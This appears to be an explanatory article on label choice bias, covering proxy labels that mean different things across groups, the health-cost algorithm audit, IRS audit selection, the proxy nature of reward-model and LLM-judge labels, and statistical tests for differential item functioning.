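# Detecting label choice bias when the training target is a convenient proxy

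## How a label can mean different things for different groups

Label choice bias is a disparity between groups that results from the outcome a predictive model's designers chose to train it on. Supervised machine learning needs examples with a recorded outcome, called the label, but this is seldom exactly the outcome the designers care about. Hospitals may use billing records as a proxy for illness, courts may use arrest records for reoffending, and companies that build chatbots may use raters' clicks for the quality of answers. The substitution may only reduce accuracy somewhat if the proxy tracks the intended outcome in the same way for everyone. But if that relationship differs between groups, a model can predict the proxy very well and still treat equally ill patients unequally, as happened with a US algorithm that used health-care costs as a proxy for need.

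### Notation and definition

The construct, Y\*, is the quantity one intends to measure or predict, and it often cannot be observed directly. The proxy label, Y, is the recorded variable that the model learns to predict instead. G is the group, X is the model's input features, and R is its output score. Social scientists have long distinguished Y\* from Y. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists tend to conflate the two, and that many of the harms discussed in the algorithmic fairness literature come from the mismatch between them.

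A label is biased between groups when

P(Y | Y\*, G) ≠ P(Y | Y\*).

A label means different things in different groups if, among cases with the same true level of the construct, knowing the group still helps to predict the label. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use the same condition for labels that the construct causes, as illness causes medical bills. When the label comes earlier in the causal chain, as when blood pressure today stands in for a stroke in ten years, they reverse the condition, requiring that the construct not depend on group once the label is known.

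*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses survey data in which Y is whether a person has ever been diagnosed with diabetes and Y\* is whether the person has the disease. It cites an estimate that 29% of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance, so P(Y = 1 | Y\* = 1) is 0.71 for the uninsured and 0.84 for the insured. The paper also assumes that nobody is diagnosed by mistake. Under that assumption, if a survey found that 10% of each group had a diagnosis, the true rates would be about 14% for the uninsured and 12% for the insured.

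*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines a label as biased when its accuracy, P(Y = Y\*), differs between groups. This definition can give a different result from comparing error rates conditional on Y\*. Suppose the label is a test result that misses a fifth of ill people in both groups and never raises a false alarm. If half of one group is ill and a tenth of the other, the label is right for 90% of the first group and 98% of the second, only because the first has more ill people to miss. Now suppose half of each group is ill, and the label's only errors are missing a fifth of the ill in one group and wrongly flagging a fifth of the healthy in the other. It is right for 90% of each group, yet it understates illness in one and overstates it in the other. Conditioning on Y\* correctly finds no bias in the first case and bias in the second.

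### Problems that look similar

If a clerk mistypes one record in twenty regardless of who the patient is, the errors add noise to Y without biasing it between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining label noise as any disagreement between the recorded and the intended label, and label bias as systematic error associated with a particular group, annotator, tool or protocol.

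Groups may also really differ in Y\*, for example because one is older and therefore sicker. The definition of label bias allows for this, since it compares only cases with the same Y\*. So whether average Y differs between groups is not evidence for or against label bias.

An unrepresentative sample is a problem with who is in the data. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, cite speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors on Black speakers as on white speakers, probably because the developers lacked recordings of Black speakers. The transcripts they did have may have been accurate. Selective labels are a related problem, which Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, also distinguish from measurement error. Courts observe rearrest only among the defendants they released, so the label is missing for everyone else.

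Finally, R may be a poor prediction of Y. To distinguish this prediction error from label bias, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which you imagine that a model predicts the label perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. Such a model would have no prediction error, but its label bias would be unchanged.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on how much these faults matter relative to each other. The researchers altered the training data in seven datasets, either removing up to all of the disadvantaged group's examples or switching up to all of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Missing examples did less harm than fairness researchers generally suppose. Switched labels could do far more harm,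 especially in combination with features that reveal a person's group. (The paper calls such features "proxies", which is a different sense from "proxy label".) The experiment has to treat the recorded labels in the test data, such as recidivism and income, as correct, so it measures the effect of the label bias the researchers added but not of any that was already there.

### The wrong concept, or the right concept measured unequally

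Label bias can arise because Y and Y\* are different concepts. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a patient's need reflects health, while a patient's costs reflect both health and access to care, so even perfectly accurate cost records would not measure need. Perfect arrest records would have the same problem as a measure of reoffending. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending, defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. This definition excludes crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes false arrests.

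The label Y can also mean different things for different groups when it is meant to measure the right quantity but its errors are larger, or more skewed in one direction, in one group. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, which is what the doctor wants to know. But Li and colleagues cite research in which the device missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach describe a study in which both men and women overstated their height on dating sites, but men did so more often and by more.

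The distinction matters mostly because the two faults need different repairs. A better sensor fixes the oximeter, but recording costs more accurately would not make cost a better measure of need. A gap between concepts also need not produce bias between groups. If each unit of illness cost the same to treat for everybody, cost would still differ from need but would rank patients from all groups fairly. Labels that people assign by judgement can have either fault, or both. A manager's promotion decisions, used to measure skill, record something other than skill and may also reflect the manager's prejudices.

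### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the records show average yearly costs of $8,000 per person in group A and $6,000 in group B. Here are two ways this could have happened.

| | Need in A (units) | Need in B (units) | Spending per unit in A | Spending per unit in B | Average cost, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending | 4 | 3 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 and $6,000 |
| Equal need | 4 | 4 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $8,000 and $6,000 |

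In the equal-spending world, group A is sicker and cost is a sound label. In the equal-need world, the groups are equally sick, but group B receives a quarter less care for the same illness. These opposite conclusions fit the same cost records. Collecting more bills would give more precise estimates of the two averages, but it wouldn't help determine which account is correct. Many other accounts also fit. For example, group B might have 3.5 units of need at about $1,714 each, or 5 units at $1,200 each.

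The general form of the problem is an equation with too many unknowns:

The distribution of the label Y in group G is P(Y | G) = Σ P(Y | Y\* = y, G) · P(Y\* = y | G), where the sum is over every level y of the construct Y\*.

The data determine the left-hand side of the equation. The right-hand side depends on how the label behaves in each group and how much of the construct each group has, both of which are unknown. A change in one can offset a change in the other, leaving the left-hand side the same. Adding the features X does not help by itself, because the same equation holds with every term conditioned on X. It helps only with a further assumption, such as that people with the same X have the same need whatever their group, which may be false.

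*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) names the assumptions behind the table's two rows. "What you see is what you get" is the belief that the observed data essentially match the construct, while the rival belief, "we're all equal", holds that groups do not differ in the construct. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains that both are assumptions because the construct typically can't be measured, so in practice nobody knows whether it is equal across groups.

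Label bias also depends on the purpose the label serves. Li and colleagues stress that a dataset has label bias only with respect to some construct. An insurer that wants to forecast its own spending can use the same column of costs without label bias, because the recorded cost, Y, is the quantity it wants to predict, Y\*.

### Why good accuracy and calibration do not help

Suppose a model trained on those bills learns the averages exactly, so that R is $8,000 for everyone in group A and $6,000 for everyone in group B. The model makes no systematic error in either group. It is also calibrated within each group, meaning that people with a given score go on to have that cost on average: E[Y | R, G] = R. A health programme then admits everybody with a score above $7,000. In the equal-spending world it admits the needier group, but in the equal-need world it turns away people who are just as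 ill as those it admits. Comparing R with Y cannot distinguish the two cases, because each variable has the same values in both.

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds, presumably for this reason. Formal fairness criteria that use the label don't solve this problem. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes them as "either meaningless or downright misleading" when the discrimination lies in the target variable itself.

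Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show the effect in real data. They trained a model to predict doctors' diabetes diagnoses from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, using a US health survey that included blood tests. Compared with a fuller label, which counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a positive blood test, the scores were too low for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Adding race to a model is the usual way to correct scores that are too high for one group and too low for another, but this model already included race and had used it to predict diagnoses rather than the fuller label.

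A small amount of error in the label can change whether a score appears fair. Earlier researchers had found COMPAS equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants, with rearrest as the outcome. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) found that a noise level of 0.04 in that outcome could be enough to upset the finding.

More labeled data can widen a disparity while appearing to narrow it. Li and colleagues took US census records in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earned over $50,000, and simulated a construct, such as deserved income, on which women did as well as men. They then let a fairness-seeking procedure choose which further records to label. As the data grew, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank when measured against recorded incomes, and men appeared to be worse served. Measured against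 the simulated construct, the gap widened and women were worse served. The researchers chose the true labels themselves in this simulation. They found the same pattern with human labels on 1,471 tweets, some in African American English, but they deliberately made that test a worst case by using, for each tweet, the rater with the largest disparity between dialects.

Educational testers faced this problem half a century ago. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, recount how T. Anne Cleary checked in the 1960s whether the SAT, the American college entrance exam, predicted college grades that were too high or too low for Black students. She found little sign of bias, but larger studies later found that the predictions were too high. This could mean that the SAT was biased in Black students' favour. Grades are also a proxy, however, and Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest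 that the SAT may be biased and the grades more so. In 1971 Robert Thorndike, another testing researcher, objected that the discussion had assumed that the criterion, the outcome being predicted, was a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure.

### What can break the tie

Something has to come in from outside the pair (Y, G). The hypothetical ledger shows what each kind of evidence would contribute.

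The easiest check is often to compare the groups on another measure of the construct. If people in groups A and B have equally many chronic illnesses, the equal-need account is more plausible, provided that doctors are equally good at finding chronic illness in both groups. That assumption is the method's weak point. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) warn that removing a disparity from one proxy does not guarantee that it is gone from another. They prefer to combine several error-prone indicators in one statistical model of the construct.

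An analyst who has several indicators, or items, can compare them with each other. Suppose that group B has lower spending on specialist visits than group A but as many emergency admissions. If emergency admissions reflect health need in the same way in both groups, the spending item may be biased. Items that the analyst trusts to be comparable across groups are called anchors, and they put both groups on a common scale. Without an anchor, all the items might be biased in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal it.

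Gold labels come from a more expensive measurement that researchers agree to treat as the construct when they check the proxy. For example, a physician might examine 200 people from each group, which would resolve the ledger's ambiguity to the extent that the physician's judgement is sound. In the diabetes survey, the blood test provides the gold labels.

If none of these is available, we can still make explicit assumptions. Suppose we are confident that spending per unit of need in group B is within 10% of the $2,000 in group A. Then need in group B lies between about 2.7 and 3.3 units, which rules out the explanation that the groups have equal need. Mikhaeil and colleagues take a similar approach to diabetes. They say one cannot infer from the diagnoses how severe the disease must be before an uninsured person is diagnosed, so they take this threshold from public health research. When such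 quantities are poorly known, they recommend varying them to see how much the predictions change.

### Reward models and LLM judges

The training and grading of chatbots have the same structure. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they build a reward model to score answers. They show a rater a prompt with two answers, and the rater clicks on the better one. From many thousands of clicks, the reward model learns to give each answer a number r, usually by assuming that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Here Y\* is which answer is really better, Y is the click, X is the text of the prompt and the answers, and R is the reward. The click may differ from the construct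 in both of the ways already described. Raters may be choosing what is pleasant to read when the developers wanted what is true, or they may be trying to judge truth and doing it worse in some languages than in others. Some developers replace the human rater with a language model, which costs less, but its choices are still a proxy for which answer is really better.

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades answers in place of a person. It receives the question, one or two answers and usually some instructions or a rubric, and it returns a grade or picks a winner. It need not have been trained for the particular task, so its standards come from the instructions and its general training, which commonly included human preference data of the kind just described. Developers use its verdicts to rank models, to filter training data and as rewards, and in each case the verdict is the proxy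 label Y. Developers often check a judge by its agreement with human graders, but this compares one proxy with another unless there is separate reason to trust the humans.

A "group" in these settings can be any partition across which the click or the verdict might change its meaning:

- the people who write the prompts, or whom the answers concern
- the raters, who may differ in severity, background or expertise
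- the dialect or language of the prompt or the answer
- the AI models under evaluation, since a judge may be kinder to one model's style than to another's at the same quality

The last of these has no counterpart in the hospital case. A judge might give model A an average score of 8 and model B an average of 6 because model A is better, or because the judge gives model A more credit for equally good work. The scores would be the same in either case.

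## Comparing the label with other measures: the health-cost audit

The hospital example in the previous section comes from a real audit. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to pick patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had the algorithm's scores, inputs and training objective, along with the patients' medical records and bills. Outsiders rarely get all of this, but they can repeat most of the audit with only the scores and the records.

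### Setting up the audit

The sample included 6,079 insured primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims data (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs, past costs), but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

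An auditor's first job is to write down what the score is for. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that want to run their own audits, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this the "ideal target" (Y\*) and contrast it with the "actual target" (Y), the variable that the algorithm predicts. In their worked example, the staff who use the score know only that it predicts "risk", and the auditor has to find the actual target in the developer's promotional material. In the hospital's case, Y\* was need for care and Y was dollars. Cost is an attractive label because many datasets include it and it needs no cleaning, as Obermeyer told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

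The auditor then needs a second measure of the construct, called H here. Obermeyer and colleagues used the number of chronic conditions that were active in the year the score was meant to predict. H is also a proxy for need, so the audit can only show whether the two proxies disagree and whether the disagreement varies by group.

### Three comparisons

Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients on average (1.90 against 1.20) and also cost more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). An auditor who compared only average costs might have wrongly concluded that the cost label favoured Black patients. Each of the three comparisons therefore holds something constant.

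**Costs given the risk score, E[Y | R, G].** At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm predicts its own label about equally well for both groups, so a shortage of Black patients in the training data is unlikely to have been the main problem. But this comparison cannot show whether cost is a fair stand-in for need (see the previous section).

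The audit compared the health of Black and White patients with the same risk score, E[H | R, G]. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. So patients with the same priority for the programme, based on their scores, were not equally ill.

A gap in health between Black patients and others with the same score doesn't prove that the label is at fault. The gap could appear even if cost were a perfect measure of need. The algorithm doesn't use race, and Black patients in this sample are sicker on average, so any illness the inputs miss would tend to leave them sicker than other patients with the same score. But they should then also cost more than those patients, by a similar proportion, and they cost only 3 or 4% more. Most of the health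 gap must therefore come from a difference in how spending relates to illness.

**Costs given health, E[Y | H, G].** Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. The gap falls to $1,144 when the comparison holds constant which illnesses patients have, not just how many. Of the three comparisons, this is the closest to the definition of label bias, with H in place of Y\*. It needs no model, so a developer could run it on a candidate label before training anything. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that less was spent on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

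The third comparison doesn't show why spending differs. The researchers suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and that discrimination and mistrust play a part. Any of these would make spending a poor measure of who needs more care, so the audit's conclusion doesn't depend on which one is responsible. Random error in the count of conditions is less of a concern because it should have made Black patients look *more* expensive at a given count. If one group is sicker on average, its members will tend to be somewhat sicker than an error-prone count indicates.

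The first two comparisons can serve as a test by themselves. *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a Brookings article by members of the same research group, recommends them to regulators. The first step is to graph the actual target against the score for each group, and the second is to do the same with the ideal target. This requires only the scores and some outcome data, so a company doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

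### Is the count of conditions any fairer than cost?

Diagnoses also depend on access to care, as they did for the uninsured diabetics in the previous section. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the audit understates the bias. For example, if the records miss a fifth of Black patients' conditions and a tenth of White patients', the recorded 4.8 and 3.8 conditions would stand for about 6.0 and 4.2, and the gap in health at the same score would be nearly twice as large. The gap in spending at equal health would grow too. For the difference at the 97th percentile to disappear, the records would have to miss about 21% of White patients' conditions, even if they were complete for Black patients. That isn't impossible, since Black patients made nearly twice as many emergency visits, and each visit is a chance to record a diagnosis. But White patients made more outpatient visits, where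 doctors presumably find much chronic disease.

The researchers added blood pressure and laboratory values to measure severity, because a count of conditions gives the same weight to mild diabetes as to diabetes that is about to cause serious complications. The readings also help with under-diagnosis, since they can reveal high blood pressure that no doctor has diagnosed. At the same risk score, Black patients' systolic pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had worse kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol readings. Using results from other studies, the researchers estimated that the differences in blood pressure and HbA1c imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

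But laboratory tests can have label bias too. In *Racial Differences in the Relationship of Glucose Concentrations and Hemoglobin A1c Levels*, Bergenstal, Gal and colleagues (2017) fitted glucose monitors to 104 Black and 104 White people with type 1 diabetes. At the same average glucose, HbA1c was 0.4 points higher in the Black participants. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Relationship Between Average Glucose Levels and HbA1c Differs by Race/Ethnicity* summarises a later study of 1,454 people with type 2 diabetes, in which the difference between Black and White patients was 0.2 to 0.6 points, depending on the glucose level. So a good part of the audit's 0.6-point gap may come from the test rather than from worse diabetes. But it would be wrong simply to subtract the 0.4 points from that gap, because Bergenstal and colleagues had too few participants with HbA1c below 6.5% to generalise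 to people in that range, and the audit's averages were 5.9% for White patients and 6.4% for Black patients.

Creatinine, the audit's kidney measure, has a similar problem. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) reports that formulas that convert creatinine into kidney function without considering race typically make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are. Who gets tested also matters, because if doctors order blood tests for Black patients only when they are visibly ill, the Black patients who are tested will be sicker than those who aren't.

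None of this applies to the blood pressure result in the same way. I would need a rather contrived explanation for all the measures together if Black patients were not sicker at the same score.

The programme can also distort the comparison, since enrolled patients receive extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect on the health measures, but costs may be more sensitive to enrolment. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) re-analysed a synthetic version of the hospital data that the team had released, and found that the error rates of cost as a proxy for chronic conditions varied substantially between enrolled and unenrolled patients, possibly because closer supervision leads to more spending on the same illnesses. An auditor of a system already in use should therefore check whether the results hold among people the system has not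 yet affected.

### Swapping the label

To see how much the choice of label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

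| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The top group in each of the three models accounts for far more than its share of every outcome, and a developer could have defended choosing any of the models. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

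The paper's most quoted result, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation that trained no new model. The simulation started with the commercial algorithm's top 3% and replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This procedure relies on the conditions patients turned out to have, which aren't known when an algorithm makes its predictions. The 46.5% therefore measures how large the disparity was, and the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label might achieve in practice.

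Doctors, who made the final enrolment decisions, corrected little of the disparity. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The team then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the two teams replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was an experiment on existing records, and the paper reports no results from clinics that used the new version. The improvement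 was also measured in chronic conditions, so if the health part of the index counted the same conditions, some of the improvement would be expected.

### Why a change in composition does not identify the right label

A label can raise a group's share of the patients selected for bad reasons, so the label with the highest share of Black patients in the table's last column is not necessarily the fairest. For example, people without a regular doctor may go to an emergency department with problems that a clinic could have handled, so a model trained on emergency costs could favour them even if they were no sicker than anyone else. Comparing accuracy doesn't show which label is fairest either, because each model in the table is the best of the three at finding the outcome it was trained on.

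Two labels can select different groups when neither is biased. A few very serious illnesses may dominate total cost, while a count of conditions gives each one equal weight, so the two labels may rank patients differently even if each means the same thing for Black and White patients. Two labels that share a bias may also select exactly the same people.

The makeup of the enrolled group also depends on the model's inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used the released synthetic data to train two models on the same label, future cost. One had 150 predictors, and the other excluded past spending and demographic details, which left 128. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps predict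 future spending partly because both reflect the same differences in access to care, and those differences don't help predict need.

An unbiased label does not guarantee an unbiased model. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proves that, in experiments that alter an applicant's apparent gender, the score can change even when the model has learned from the true label.

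The label swap tests how much the choice of label affects a decision. If the composition of the selected group barely changes, the choice between those labels may matter little for that decision, though all of them could still be wrong. If it changes a lot, someone has to justify one label on other grounds. In the hospital case, those grounds were the gap in spending between equally healthy groups of patients and the readings that supported the same conclusion.

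### Later audits

Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same kind of bias in a public, nationally representative US survey, and models trained to predict expense inherited it. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* reports replications with other partners and describes label choice bias as the most common mechanism encountered in work with dozens of organisations. It gives no count, and organisations that seek help with bias are not a random sample, so this doesn't show how common the problem is in general.

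More recent work has tried to do the check with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisits the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions with a metric called AEquity, which is based on how readily a model can learn a label within each group. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough for the metric to flag the cost labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* uses no second measure and looks for groups in which a model's predictions often disagree with the human annotations. The method detected a raised error rate in a real set of skin images with no artificially added errors. But a model that has learned the annotators' systematic mistakes will agree with their annotations, so the researchers treat the results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of its size.

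Some developers still make only the first comparison. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a 2024 model for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and compares predicted with observed costs by race. That check suits a model used to forecast spending, but not one used to decide who needs care.

The most thorough later audit of this kind, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025), studied how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects people for tax audits among those who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They also had an unusually good second measure, the underreported tax found when the IRS audits taxpayers at random, whether or not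 they look suspicious.

Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often. Elzayn and colleagues then simulated different rules for choosing whom to audit, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%.

| Who gets audited | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, non-Black claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
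| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the label reverses the disparity. Prediction error cannot explain the reversal, because the rows based on true amounts are in effect the Oracle Test from the previous section, run on real data. The reversal happens because the claimants who underreport the most tend to hide business income, and these claimants are disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits more often involve children the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error that appears more common on Black claimants' returns.

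Whether this counts as label bias depends on what the audits are for. Government documents describe the main selection programme as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and for that purpose overclaims are the right label. If the purpose is to find unpaid tax, overclaims are a biased proxy. The returns with the largest true underreporting averaged $22,578 in unreported tax, compared with $9,595 for those with the largest overclaims. Audits of business income also cost more to carry out, so comparing the labels on revenue requires subtracting audit costs first.

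## Testing labels built from several items: differential item functioning

The hospital auditors could compare costs with a count of chronic conditions, and the tax researchers had random audits. An analyst without a second measure of the construct can sometimes examine the label's parts instead. Many labels are totals. A depression score adds up the answers to ten questions, an illness index counts diagnoses, and an exam mark counts correct answers. Comparing the items with each other can reveal one that behaves differently from the others in one group. Educational testers call this behavior differential item functioning (DIF).

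Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the idea to a definition that the testing researcher Scheuneman gave in 1979. An item is unbiased if people with the same ability have the same probability of answering it correctly, whatever group they belong to. If Y_j is the response to item j, this means

P(Y_j | Y\*, G) = P(Y_j | Y\*),

which is the earlier condition for an unbiased label, applied to one item at a time.

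### Matching before comparing

As with any label, a difference in group averages can't show whether an item has DIF. The reference group is the group, often the majority, that testers use as the standard of comparison. The focal group is the one they suspect is at a disadvantage.

Suppose that 40% of low-ability people and 80% of high-ability people answer an item correctly, whichever group they are in. If 70% of the reference group has high ability but only 30% of the focal group does, then 68% of the reference group and 52% of the focal group will answer correctly. The item has no DIF despite this 16-point gap. Testers call a group difference that comes from the construct itself "impact".

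Conversely, an item can have DIF even when both groups answer it correctly at the same rate. Suppose the item is harder for the focal group, so that only 25% of its low-ability members and 65% of its high-ability members answer correctly. If half of the reference group and seven-eighths of the focal group have high ability, then 60% of each group gets the item right.

### Item response models

Nobody observes ability directly, so testers infer it from the responses by using a model. They usually write the construct as θ instead of Y\*. The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model,

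logit P(Y_j = 1 | θ) = θ − b,

where b is the item's difficulty and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log odds. A person whose θ equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a person one unit higher has a 73% chance. The reward model in the first section has the same form, with two answers in place of a person and an item.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which determines how steeply the probability rises with θ:

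logit P(Y_j = 1 | θ) = a(θ − b).

To allow for DIF, we can let the focal group have its own version of the formula:

logit P(Y_j = 1 | θ, focal) = a(θ − b) + δ + γθ.

The extra part, δ + γθ, is the difference in log odds between a focal-group member and a reference-group member with the same θ. The DIF is uniform if γ is zero, because this difference is then the same at every level of ability, and non-uniform otherwise. For example, an item might have a difficulty of 0 in both groups but a discrimination of 1 in the reference group and 0.5 in the focal group. At θ = 2, the chances of success are 88% in the reference group and 73% in the focal group. At θ = −2, they are 12% and 27%, so the item favours the focal group.

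The same ideas apply to questionnaires, where people endorse items instead of getting them right or wrong. *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS) in patients* compared 828 women with 828 men on a ten-item scale. The items on crying, self-blame and worry had equal discriminations for both sexes but different thresholds, so women and men moved to a higher answer at different levels of depression. A developer who trained a model on the total score would be including three items whose meaning differs slightly between women and men.

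### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The Mantel–Haenszel test needs no item response model. The analyst sorts people into strata by total score, compares the groups within each stratum, and pools the results. In a stratum of n people, let r1 and r0 be the numbers of reference-group members who do and do not endorse the item, and let f1 and f0 be the same numbers for the focal group. The common odds ratio is

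α = Σ(r1 · f0 / n) ÷ Σ(r0 · f1 / n),

where the sums run over the strata. A value of 1 means no DIF. A value above 1 means that reference-group members have higher odds of endorsing the item than focal-group members in the same stratum.

Here is a small example with two strata and 100 people from each group in each stratum.

| Stratum | Reference: endorse | Reference: do not | Focal: endorse | Focal: do not |
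|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 65 | 35 |

The common odds ratio is

α = (40 × 75 / 200 + 80 × 35 / 200) ÷ (60 × 25 / 200 + 20 × 65 / 200) = 29 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.07.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts this ratio to a "delta" by multiplying its logarithm by −2.35. Here the delta is −2.35 × ln 2.07 ≈ −1.71, and the negative sign means that the item favours the reference group. The variance of ln α is

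Var(ln α) = Σ[(r1·f0 + α·r0·f1)(r1 + f0 + α(r0 + f1)) / n²] ÷ [2(Σ r1·f0 / n)²],

which comes to about 0.050. Its square root is 0.224, and multiplying by 2.35 gives a standard error of about 0.53 for the delta.

ETS sorts items into three classes, described in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025). An item is in class A, negligible DIF, if its delta is smaller than 1 in absolute value or not significantly different from zero. It is in class C, large DIF, if the absolute value of its delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in class B.

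The item in the example is class B. Although 1.71 is more than the 1.5 needed for class C and more than three standard errors from zero, it is only 0.71 beyond 1. That is about 1.35 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645. With three times as many people and the same percentages, the standard error would fall to about 0.30 and the item would move to class C. An item's class depends on the sample size as well as the size of the DIF, so comparing the number of class C items between a large group and a small one is misleading.

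### Logistic regression

The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF, because an advantage for one group in the low strata may cancel an advantage for the other in the high strata. Logistic regression deals with this by letting the gap between the groups vary with the matching score, S:

logit P(Y_j = 1) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G).

If β₃ is zero, then β₂ measures uniform DIF. A β₃ that differs from zero indicates non-uniform DIF.

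In the example, let S be 0 in the low stratum and 1 in the high stratum, and let G be 1 for the focal group. Then β₂ is −0.69 and β₃ is −0.07. The standard error of β₃ is about 0.45, so there is no evidence of non-uniform DIF. Without the interaction term, β₂ is about −0.73, which matches in magnitude the log of the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio (ln 2.07 ≈ 0.73).

### Comparing item parameters

Analysts who are willing to assume an item response model can fit it in each group and compare the results. Lord's test, for example, divides the difference between an item's two estimated difficulties by its standard error:

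z = (b_focal − b_reference) ÷ √(Var(b_focal) + Var(b_reference)).

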